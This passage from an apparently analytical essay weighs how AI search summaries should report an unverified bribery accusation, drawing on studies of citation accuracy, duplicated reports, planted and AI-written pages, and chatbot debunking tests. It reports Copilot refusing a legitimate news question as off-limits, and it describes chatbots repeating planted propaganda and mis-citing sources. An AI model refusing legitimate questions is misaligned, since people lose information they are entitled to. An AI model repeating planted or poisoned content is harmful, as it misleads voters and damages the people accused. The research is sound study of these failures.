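They also tested whether copies make language models more likely to accept false claims. The models read reports about invented people and judged whether each claim was true. After one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21%. After three identical reports from different outlets, those rates rose to 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate. These models are small or no longer current, and newer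 ones may accept fewer false claims.

Telling the model about the copying doesn't reliably solve the problem. A note that all the reports were reprints of one story had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims but also rejected true ones.

It is safer to remove the copies before the model sees them and keep only the earliest report. Software can find copies by comparing short sequences of words. This method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared names, numbers and quotations, because independent reporters usually add new ones and reworded copies usually don't. This comparison caught 91% of the articles phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs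 in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source. Neither method detects people who agree on a lie and write it up separately.

For Holt, the software would also have to compare the videos, since six accounts can post the same video with six different captions. The number of reposts still measures how far the accusation has spread. A summary could describe the video as widely shared, but "six sources report" would be wrong.

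### Labeling the kind of source

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) classify the pages that AI systems cite about political parties by type of publisher. Their categories include the party itself, rival parties, news media, governments, universities, and platforms or private sites where people can publish freely. Two AI systems identify each publisher from the web address and registration records, and a person decides when the two disagree.

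A summary could include plain versions of these labels in its sentences, such as "her opponent" or "an anonymous account". Labels are especially useful for campaign material that looks like neutral information. In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Mike Gehrke describes pages titled "What Voters Need to Know" on the websites of both Democratic campaigns. The pages were hard to find from the rest of the site and seemed to contain guidance on campaign messages, but they appeared in AI-generated summaries. Adding "according to the candidate's campaign" would have shown voters that the information came from a campaign rather than a neutral source.

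### How often citations hold up

Xu and colleagues found that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support. They used a language model to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and two people who rechecked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

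The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not read social media pages and some weather pages had changed by the time they collected them. If social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited such posts, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. On political searches, the pages supported 93.65% of claims, but Google showed only 162 overviews for those searches during the study.

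These figures probably miss a problem with accusations. The researchers' rules for extracting claims kept facts about the world and excluded statements about the sources themselves, so an overview that changed "her opponent says Holt sold her vote" to "Holt sold her vote" could pass.

The New York Times commissioned a separate analysis from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi took 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. It searched Google for them in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

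Those last two figures match a comparison of only 158 searches in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). They are shares of all the overviews in that comparison, including incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the increase would be from about 42% to 60%. Webb also gives results for a larger set of 1,609 overviews from early 2026.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
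|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending on Google | Difficult factual questions |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Claims checked | 98,020 | 4,876 |
| Text used for the check | Full cited pages, except social media | Passages that Google's links pointed to |
| Claims without support | 11.0% | 33% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 41.9% | 39% (correct answers only) |

Much of the gap between 11% and 33% may come from the text each team checked claims against. Oumi looked only at the passage each link pointed to, so it could count a claim as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. The two teams still found similar shares of fully supported overviews, partly because Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each and Oumi's only about three.

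Google said Oumi's study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb answers that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on a version of the test that Google corrected. Errors in SimpleQA could distort the accuracy figures, but they hardly affect the citation figures, because checking whether a page supports a sentence doesn't require the official answer. Google's complaint about unrealistic searches is more convincing. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported claims, so it benefits from showing that people need them.

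### How a correct answer gets a wrong citation

A language model may get a fact from its training data or from one page, then cite a different page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a citation doesn't prove the page influenced the sentence. If the model adds a citation after writing the answer, it may choose a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact. For example, a summary could correctly say that Holt denies taking a bribe but link to her campaign's page about schools.

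An overview can also be wrong when an accurate source is linked or shown beside it. One overview in Oumi's test linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The Times also reported that a man asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it. A company that checked only the quality of the linked pages would have missed both errors.

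### Few people open the links

Attribution would do little good if voters had to click to see it. Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, and on a link inside the summary in 1%, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

Supporters can reply that the most important information should be in the sentence itself. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a shift from choosing among sources to reading one answer "delivered in one voice". A summary that includes "her opponent said" and "her campaign replied" shows even readers who never open a link that several people are speaking.

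The links still matter to the few readers who use them. If 50,000 people read a summary about Holt and 1% click, 500 people will follow a link, and one may be a reporter or a member of her staff. Links to exact passages also save these readers time. Guan's reviewers needed 9 seconds to check a claim when the citation led to a short passage and 31 seconds with the system that cited documents.

### Planted and AI-written pages

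A citation can make a bad page look trustworthy. While investigating a Texas businessman in 2026, ProPublica found a website for a company he had incorporated. The site claimed that the company had more than 850 employees and oil storage sites around the world. The reporters could find no trace of the executives, and the phone numbers they called were dead. Everything on the website appeared to be fictional, but Google's AI Overview described the business as real and listed it among the winners of an industry award.

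Google told ProPublica that there may be no high-quality pages matching such uncommon searches. The hosting company took the site down after the reporters contacted it.

"According to a website created this year under the company's name" would have been accurate and given readers a reason to be suspicious. "According to the company's website" would not have solved the problem, because nobody had established who made the site, and a lawyer for the businessman's refinery company said the company had no connection with it.

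Some AI systems are more exposed to planted pages than others. Mochizuki and colleagues asked three models about the positions of political parties in the United States and Japan. For American parties, 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations led to platforms and private sites with no editor, compared with at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. The researchers measured where planting a page would be easy but did not look for planted pages.

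They also found that answers about the party in power relied less on that party's own pages. In GPT-5's answers about the Republicans, 10.3% of citations led to the party's own sites, compared with 86.8% for the other American parties. But the other parties included three small ones as well as the Democrats, so the gap doesn't show that Republicans are easier to target than Democrats. A party's own site is also a poor source for judging an accusation against its candidate, even if it is hard for outsiders to tamper with.

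AI-written pages are already common among the sources AI search tools cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. About 16% of the pages they could read appeared to be AI-generated, with Copilot citing the largest share and ChatGPT the smallest. For political questions, 11.1% of all cited pages, including those they couldn't read, appeared to be AI-generated. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of articles from sites known for publishing AI-written text, so the real share may be higher.

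Text written by AI isn't necessarily false, but one person could use AI to turn a single accusation against Holt into many pages that look like separate reports. Software that compares word sequences would miss the connection. Tracing names and quotations would help, though someone who knew about this check could try to get around it. Supporters of attribution can fairly say that naming the page at least exposes it. Neither the candidate nor the company can easily trace a planted claim when a summary repeats it without a source.

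### Exact attribution still spreads the accusation

Even if a summary attributes the claim perfectly, readers still learn that someone has accused Holt of taking a bribe. Attributing claims also gives her opponent an incentive to make accusations, because summaries will include any he makes in public, with or without evidence.

Supporters answer that if an opponent's charge proves false, attribution lets voters hold it against him. This is a good argument for reporting what named people say, but it hardly applies to an anonymous account that its owner can abandon the next day. The legal privileges for reporting accusations wouldn't cover the anonymous video either. The case for attribution is therefore weakest in the first hours, when the video is the only source.

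As with a warning, a company can limit the harm by showing the answer only to people who ask about the bribe.

### The answer about Ana Holt

A careless summary would read, "According to multiple reports, Ana Holt took a bribe," followed by six links to reposts. A checker that ignored who made the claim would approve all six links.

A good version would say, "An anonymous X account posted a video at 9 a.m. today accusing Ana Holt of taking a bribe. Her opponent said this afternoon that she 'sold her vote'. Holt's campaign denies the accusation and quotes her as saying, 'I have never taken money from a contractor.' The other posts we found repeat the same video."

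Each of the first three sentences would link to the page where the statement first appeared, with a label such as "anonymous account" or "candidate's campaign". The answer would not link to the local news story. The company should also save a copy of each page, since the account may delete the video and either campaign may edit its statement overnight. If someone identifies the account's owner before the polls open, the company must replace "anonymous" with the owner's name, which may be more informative to voters than anything else in the answer.

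## The case for saying what the evidence shows

Suppose that two days after the video about Ana Holt appears, a fact-checking site proves it false. A summary that only attributes claims would then read, "An anonymous X account accuses Ana Holt of taking a bribe. Her campaign denies it. A fact-checking site calls the accusation false." This is accurate, but the voter asked whether Holt took the money and got a list of what three parties say. Only the fact-checking site investigated, and the summary gives the voter no reason to trust it more than the other two.

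Supporters of stating the evidence would have the summary say first that the accusation is false, and then explain how the fact-checkers know. Most voters never open the links, so if the summary doesn't tell them the answer, they usually don't find out. Such a summary also helps whoever made the video, because Holt can still lose votes over an accusation that reporters have disproved if people think of it as "disputed". Under the same rule, the summary would say that Holt took the money if reporters found proof that she did.

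### Finding the evidence

The software first has to look for people who have checked the accusation. A search for "Ana Holt bribe" mostly finds reposts, so it should also search for fact-checks, court filings, campaign finance reports and records of where Holt was on the day of the alleged bribe. Language models can be good at this. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that an AI tool had found him a refutation that existed only in Turkish.

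Official records are not always reliable. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that many of the dead links in chatbots' answers led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He doesn't know what chatbots will do if agencies they used to rely on publish false information. The danger for a candidate is that officials allied with her opponent could announce an investigation of her. A summary can treat the announcement as proof of the investigation, but not of wrongdoing.

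The software could also examine the video itself. Since August 2026, a California law has required AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots don't look for the labels. Norden said Gemini was the only chatbot his team saw reading them. Gemini reported what it found in the file and told users to look for other sources as well, which is about as much as a label can support.

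### Weighing pages that disagree

Counting pages would fail here, even though it is the simplest way to settle a disagreement. Of the ten pages about Holt, seven support the accusation and two deny it, and a single fact-check would hardly change that count.

A better method is to estimate how much more likely each page is to exist if Holt took the bribe than if she didn't, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each independent page gives the new odds. Suppose one in ten anonymous accusations of this kind proves true, so the odds that Holt took the bribe start at 1 to 9. People repost such videos whether they are true or not, so each repost has a ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds. Her opponent would attack her and her campaign would deny the accusation either way, so their statements change little too. After all ten pages, the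 odds are still about 1 to 9.

Now a fact-checker publishes a page showing that Holt was somewhere else when, according to the video, she took the money. If such a finding is 50 times more likely when the accusation is false, this one page outweighs the other ten and lowers the odds that the accusation is true to 1 to 450, or about a 0.2% chance.

The numbers are invented, and no company could measure them well enough to show them to voters. But the method shows why a page that describes an investigation should count for more than any number of pages that repeat a claim, and why the software can't just look for the word "false" on a fact-checking site. In the James Talarico case, Lead Stories called the real former student, and that call was strong evidence. A site that rated the videos false only because Talarico denied them would have added almost no evidence.

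All of this depends on knowing who published a page. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them.

### Correcting the question and updating the answer

If a voter asks "Why did Ana Holt take the bribe?" after the fact-check, the answer's first sentence has to say that the accusation is false. A correction further down may come too late. NPR describes how Meta AI answered a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, and it repeated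 this at the end.

The answer also has to change as new reporting arrives. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers have found that language models may handle a false claim much better once fact-checks of it are in their training data. That won't help Holt, because a fact-check published this morning won't be in any model's training data before the election. The software has to find it by searching, and the company has to delete any answer it stored the night before.

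After a chatbot's first answer, Caulfield asks it to look at the evidence and sources again and summarize them, and he says the second response is usually better. A search company could have its software do this automatically for accusations against candidates, though this would make the answer slower.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The test that NPR published with NewsGuard in August 2026 shows that chatbots can often do this work. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions, and collected results from four search engines.

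To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with an accurate reply or challenge the false premise, analyze the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages met it less often, but still in most cases. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the story, Bing's summaries usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

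NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary links, this time counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. Chatbots failed less often than the links, and AI summaries failed more often. The comparison favored the links because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. One good article near the bottom was enough to pass, even if few people would have clicked it. The comparison therefore understates the chatbots' advantage over links, and the gap between summaries and links may be smaller in practice.

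Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first point is fair for answers that were partly right, but the second is weaker for elections, because hardly anyone asks about an accusation until the day it spreads, when thousands may ask at once. After NPR shared the questions that Microsoft's Bing had failed, Bing no longer produced summaries for them.

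### The Brennan Center brief

The Brennan Center's August brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, tested six chatbots on familiar false claims about American elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. The researchers posed as people who believed these claims, using the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers. Language models tend to agree with their users, so Norden expected some of the chatbots to agree. All six disputed every claim, even when the researchers kept pressing them.

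The details were much less reliable. Norden's team found factual errors in a third of the answers and broken links or misleading citations in a third. Half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six had both. In Ahmed's example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

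An error like this matters more in an answer about a candidate. If a summary rightly calls the video about Holt false but gets the date of her alibi wrong, the people who made the video can use the mistake to dismiss the whole answer.

ISD reached a similar result in June when it asked six models leading questions about election controversies in ten states. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of 300 English answers and affirmed it in four. But they did better on specific fraud allegations from past elections than on less specific claims about voting machines or "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots). Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina.

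Hesitation may have been reasonable there. After the 2018 election, North Carolina officials found that an operative working for a Republican congressional candidate had run an illegal absentee ballot scheme, and ordered a new election. A model that mentioned this case could look evasive to a grader who expected a flat denial. A system that learned to refute every fraud claim would do well on most of these tests but would wrongly deny real fraud.

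### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

Australian research is less favorable to Google. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, describes a study of first-page Google results from one week in January 2026. The researchers searched for "chemtrails", the theory that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret program to change the weather, and the "15-minute city", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents. They used both ordinary wording and wording that suggested belief in a conspiracy.

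The overviews generally rejected both theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. An overview for the search "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" said critics focus on the "control aspect", "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". One overview linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book, for sale on Amazon.

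| Reported by | Systems | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Six chatbots | 15 recent false stories from foreign states | Debunked about three quarters of the time |
| NPR | AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo | The same 15 stories | Debunked in a smaller majority |
| Hendrix | Six chatbots | Familiar falsehoods about US elections | Every theory disputed, but half of answers had an error or bad citation |
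| ISD | Six models | Election controversies in ten states | 91% of English answers refuted the claim |
| Kasianenko and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | 15-minute cities | 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a debate |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The researchers used different standards. An AI Overview that called a claim "debated" would have counted against Google in Australia but might have been rated only "muddled" in NPR's test. Even if one overview in eight treats a false claim as a debate, most may not, which fits NPR's finding that Google usually debunked the stories.

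The age of the claim probably explains more. Scientists and journalists have been refuting the chemtrail theory since the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results about it after researchers complained in 2015. The same product handled that theory better than the newer ones about 15-minute cities in the same week, although two subjects are too few to rule out other explanations. The falsehoods the Brennan Center examined repeat even older stories about machines and mail ballots, which Americans hear at every election.

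Norden finds this repetition somewhat reassuring, because a model can use most of the facts that disproved one story about mail ballots to rebut the next. That doesn't work for an accusation against a candidate, since information about other politicians can't establish whether Holt took a bribe.

### When nobody has checked

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) examined why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. A month earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers, and suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from.

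The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and two thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. They cited none in answers to questions about widely debunked claims. If Russia had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up in answers to both kinds of question.

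This is good evidence that data voids explain the citations, but weaker evidence that they explain the false claims, because only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim relied on a Pravda link. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out hallucination. People can also exploit data voids on purpose. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found that ten leading AI models repeated stories from Storm-1516, the group behind the fake Talarico videos, almost 32% of the time.

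A void also makes it tempting to describe a bad source as one side of a dispute. Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing their claims presented them as part of "conflicting reports". If one side has only an anonymous video, that phrase makes its claim sound better supported than it is.

Neither NPR's test nor the Brennan Center's measured what chatbots do in the first hours. ISD warns that its results may not extend to new or very local claims. Twelve hours into the Holt case, even a system that searches and weighs sources well and catches false premises has no finding to report.

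A search summary may fall back on "There is no evidence that Ana Holt took a bribe." This sentence can mean that reporters searched her bank records and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Suppose that one in ten such accusations is true. If reporters would have confirmed a real bribe within 12 hours only 5% of the time, their silence after 12 hours lowers the chance that Holt is guilty from 10% to about 9.5%. If they have spent two days on records that would reveal a real bribe 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 2%. Voters would read the same sentence in both cases, and many would take it to mean that someone had cleared her.

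A summary can still give useful information about where an untested claim came from. When asked in NPR's test how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This showed the user how weak the evidence was without claiming to know the right number.

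### Whether a search company should judge

Many people would object to a search company deciding what is true about a candidate. A mistake by Google could reach most of the voters in a district, while a newspaper's mistake misleads its own readers, who can buy a different paper. The company also has business with whoever wins, and American defamation law gives it a reason to lean toward calling damaging claims false, since only the candidate is likely to sue. Using fact-checkers' verdicts doesn't remove the problem, because the company still has to choose which fact-checkers to trust, and many Republicans consider fact-checkers biased.

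Supporters reply that a company can't avoid judging. When AI Mode declined to say who won the 2020 election, people rightly did not take its answer as neutral. Treating a settled fact as an open question misinforms voters, just as treating an open question as settled does.

The reply is convincing for election results and for videos that reporters have shown to be fake, but it doesn't justify a verdict on an accusation that nobody has tested. The company can also keep its judgments narrow. It can say that a video is false, a claim voters can check against the fact-checkers' evidence, without needing to judge whether Holt is honest.

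A company could limit its own discretion by publishing the standard it uses. It might call an accusation false only if someone independent of both campaigns has investigated it, found it false and explained their method, and no other independent investigation has contradicted that finding. The standard for calling an accusation true should be at least as strict. If two serious investigations reach different conclusions, the summary should include both and the points on which they differ.

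### The answer at 12 hours and at 48 hours

At 9 p.m. on the first day, the summary would read: "Nobody has established whether Ana Holt took a bribe. The only source we found for the accusation is a video that an anonymous X account posted this morning. The video shows no documents, and Holt's campaign denies the accusation. We found no report by anyone who has investigated it."

This is close to a good warning, but it adds the assessment that the accusation rests on one video with no supporting documents. The software can make that assessment only if it has examined the video and recognized the reposts as copies. Otherwise, it should leave the assessment out.

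Suppose the video says a contractor handed Holt cash at a restaurant on the evening of March 3. Two days later, a fact-checking site reports that the restaurant had closed in January and that a public recording shows Holt at a council meeting that evening. The summary should now read: "The video accusing Ana Holt of taking a bribe is false. It says a contractor paid her at a restaurant on the evening of March 3, but the restaurant had closed in January, and a public recording shows Holt at a council meeting that evening."

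The links would lead to the fact-check and the recording. The answer doesn't include the broader claim that Holt has never taken a bribe, because the fact-checkers investigated only one alleged payment and nobody could prove the broader claim.

If reporters had instead published bank records showing that the contractor paid Holt $30,000 in March, the summary should open with the payment, name the newspaper and include her explanation, such as that the money was a loan. It should not call the payment a bribe based on the records alone, because they show that the contractor paid her but not whether she promised anything in return.

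## Where the four views disagree

None of the four answers about Ana Holt would say on the first night whether she took a bribe. Their supporters disagree about how much voters should read about the accusation before anyone has checked it. They weigh the possible harms differently and make different predictions about how voters would react to the same words.

### Spreading a false accusation or hiding a true one

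A short formula makes the disagreement about harm more precise. Let p be the chance that the accusation is true, and b the share of readers who believe it after reading the answer. F is the harm when a reader believes a false accusation, and M is the harm when a reader misses a true one. The expected cost per reader is:

(1 − p) × b × F + p × (1 − b) × M

The first half covers the possibility that Holt is innocent and the readers who believe the accusation are wrong. The second covers the possibility that she took the bribe and the other readers are wrong.

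Suppose the accusation has a 20% chance of being true (p = 0.2), and believing a falsehood is three times as bad as missing a truth (F = 3, M = 1). The harm is then 0.2 + 2.2b, where b is the share of readers who believe the accusation. This equals 0.42 if 10% of readers believe it and 1.08 if 40% do.

Each extra believer adds (1 − p) × F to the expected harm and removes p × M. Fewer believers are therefore better when p is below F/(F + M), which is 75% with these numbers, and more believers are better when p is above it.

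| Chance the accusation is true | Cost if 10% believe it | Cost if 40% believe it | Cost if 90% believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) uses the same kind of threshold to decide when software should treat an edit as vandalism, and points out that acting on the less probable possibility can be the right choice. Even if there were a 60% chance that Holt took the bribe, an answer that convinced fewer people of her guilt would do less harm.

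Someone who cares more about exposing corruption might reverse the harms, with F = 1 and M = 3. The threshold then falls to 25%, which is still above p = 20%. At that probability, higher belief is better only if missing a truth is more than four times as bad as believing a falsehood. People with quite different values can therefore agree to keep belief low when an accusation comes from an anonymous account. Their values matter more when the chance that an accusation is true is close to even.

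Staying silent doesn't necessarily keep belief low. Showing only links doesn't reduce b to zero, because some readers will click through to the video. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people were less likely to end their browsing session when there was no AI Overview, so showing only links may send more of them to the reposts.

Suppose 30% of the people who ask about the bribe believe the claim after seeing only links, compared with 20% after seeing a warning. The loss is then 0.86 for showing only links and 0.64 for the warning, so the warning is better. If only 15% believed the claim after seeing only links, the loss for that option would be 0.53, and it would be better than the warning.

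All these numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. It treats belief as yes or no, although the experiments on innuendo suggest that readers can think less of Holt without believing she took a bribe. It also ignores that repeating accusations in summaries encourages attackers.

The formula also assumes that the same share of readers will believe an accusation whether it is true or false. An answer that follows good evidence can reduce the expected loss by leading more readers to believe a true accusation than a false one. If 70% of readers believed the accusation when it was true and only 10% when it was false, the expected loss at p = 0.2 would be 0.30. This is a strong argument for saying what the evidence shows, but it applies only when evidence is available.

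*QuickStop* (2019), a method for deciding when to label a story as misinformation, adds a penalty for every period in which a false story spreads, but none for true news. In an election, time should carry a penalty in both cases, because people who vote before reporters confirm a true accusation can't take it into account.

The chance that an accusation is true also changes while it remains unresolved. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* examined 330 rumor threads about nine news events. Most true rumors were confirmed within two hours, while false ones tended to take about 14 hours to debunk. Suppose reporters would have confirmed 60% of true accusations and refuted 40% of false ones after 12 hours. An accusation that started with a 20% chance of being true would then have about a 14% chance if it were still unresolved. The drop would probably be smaller in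 Holt's case, since a bribe takes longer to investigate than most breaking news.

Supporters of giving no summary should reconsider if showing only links leaves more people believing false accusations than a warning does. Supporters of a warning should reconsider if warnings make people who ask about an accusation more likely to believe it. Supporters of attribution should worry if opponents make more baseless charges once summaries begin to quote them. People who want summaries to state what the evidence shows should support waiting longer before giving a verdict if early verdicts often turn out to be wrong.

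### Whether voters heed warnings and sources

Two people who agree on F and M can still prefer different answers because they expect different values of b. The experiments on belief support both sides, since hedges made people accept fewer wrong medical answers but did little to protect strangers who were the subject of hearsay.

Isabel Linzer told CyberScoop that most people are still best served by going directly to local sources for election information. That is good advice for voters who follow it, but a company needs a rule that also works for people who don't open any sources.

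Removing the summary can also remove some of the better sources. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first page of results. Those sources wouldn't help on Holt's first night, when no site has a reliable report on the bribe, but they could help a day later.

When ISD asked AI products leading questions about election controversies, GPT-5.5 and Grok referred users to reliable sources in more than 90% of their answers, while Meta's Muse Spark did so in 42% of its English answers. We don't know how many voters would have followed these referrals.

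Supporters of abstention should accept a warning if voters who read one remember the next day that nobody has confirmed the accusation, and think no less of Holt than voters who saw only links. If the warning fails that test, its supporters should give it up. Attribution achieves little if an accusation from an anonymous account damages Holt as much as one from a newspaper. If a summary states what the evidence shows, voters may reject a well-supported verdict because it comes from a search company. If they do, supporters of this approach have reason to put the fact-checkers' names and evidence before the verdict.

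### Whether a company may judge claims about candidates

All four approaches require some judgment, at least about which accusations are unconfirmed and whom to quote. The dispute is over whether the company may also call an accusation true or false.

Jonathan Nagler, who studies social media and politics at New York University, analyzed questions to Grok and ChatGPT and found that people asked for political facts much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). "Did Ana Holt take a bribe?" is a question of fact, so a company that answers it isn't telling anyone how to vote, but the company may not know the answer.

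*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) supports a position between silence and independent judgment, in which a company reports fact-checkers' verdicts without reaching its own. In tests using PolitiFact's archive of more than 25,000 checked claims, language models were unreliable fact-checkers even with reasoning and web search, but they did well when the researchers gave them a curated database of fact-checks. Newer models may need less help, although the researchers doubted that general improvements in AI would solve the problem.

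Current models also perform worst when the evidence is poor. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. It scored each answer on whether it represented the evidence accurately, avoided steering the reader and expressed the right amount of certainty. In the German test, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% when the researchers removed the evidence, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a passage that contradicted it. A party's position is easier to establish than a bribe, so the scores for new accusations could well be lower.

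The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the EBU, describes an error that would be especially dangerous in a verdict. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. In the same way, a summary could cite the local news story about Holt as evidence of her innocence because the story doesn't mention a bribe.

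Supporters of abstention should be reassured if, over several elections, few verdicts are reversed and error rates are similar for both parties. If verdicts wrongly clear one party's candidates, people who favor them should become less confident in that approach. People who favor warnings or attribution often want to leave the judgment to voters. They should reconsider if voters routinely mistake "unconfirmed" for "false" or think the company endorses an accusation it quotes, because voters would then be reading the answers as verdicts.

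### Whether one rule should cover every claim

A single rule is easier to publish and to check. The Press Council of India has a very strict one for elections, under which newspapers "shall not publish unverified allegations against any candidate/party". The council has since repeated the rule, Lokmat Times reported. If a search company followed this rule, a summary on the first night could not mention the accusation, even with a warning or a named source. But in the same guidelines, the council tells newspapers not to leave out important points a candidate raises, and Holt's opponent might say her alleged bribe is one.

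Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy makes more distinctions. Editors should leave out an allegation against a public figure unless several reliable outside sources document it. If major newspapers report that a politician allegedly had an affair, the article should say only that the affair was alleged and include any denial. Editors can't use social media posts by anyone other than the article's subject as sources. For people who are not public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime until a court has convicted them.

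Under this policy, an article about Holt would leave out the video. That suits an encyclopedia, whose editors can wait months for better sources. But a voter who asks about the bribe the night before an election needs an answer before voting, so the policy is a better guide to what a summary should say about Holt in general than about the video.

Google already treats the searches it suggests differently from the searches people type themselves. Its Autocomplete feature is not supposed to suggest searches that take a position for or against a political figure, or that accuse someone of a serious malevolent act without well-established evidence. Google also tries to keep unconfirmed rumors out of its suggestions after a news event. People can still type any of these searches.

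NWPB's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches* reports that when Google announced the election part of the policy in 2020, its executive David Graff said the company wanted to be careful about what it highlighted because autocomplete was so prominent. Graff accepted that the policy would block some harmless suggestions. His argument applies even more to an AI Overview, which appears above the results and is written in full sentences.

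Other proposals deal with AI answers directly. Jessica Brandt argues in her Council on Foreign Relations article that chatbots should tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, especially close to an election. ISD wants developers to test their models on new and very local false claims that few people have fact-checked. Peters and colleagues propose a standard they call epistemic modesty, which penalizes answers that are too certain when the evidence is weak or too uncertain when the evidence is clear.

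The BBC and EBU toolkit also counts a refusal to answer a legitimate news question as a failure. Its example is the Frosta case, in which a Norwegian doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot told a user the subject was off-limits, although it was one of the biggest news stories in Norway. Anyone who wants a search engine to refuse to discuss every unproven accusation has to defend that refusal too.

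Election authorities have said less about this problem. Brazil's electoral court and the European Commission cover AI answers in their rules or guidelines, but neither settles what a summary should say about an accusation that nobody has checked.

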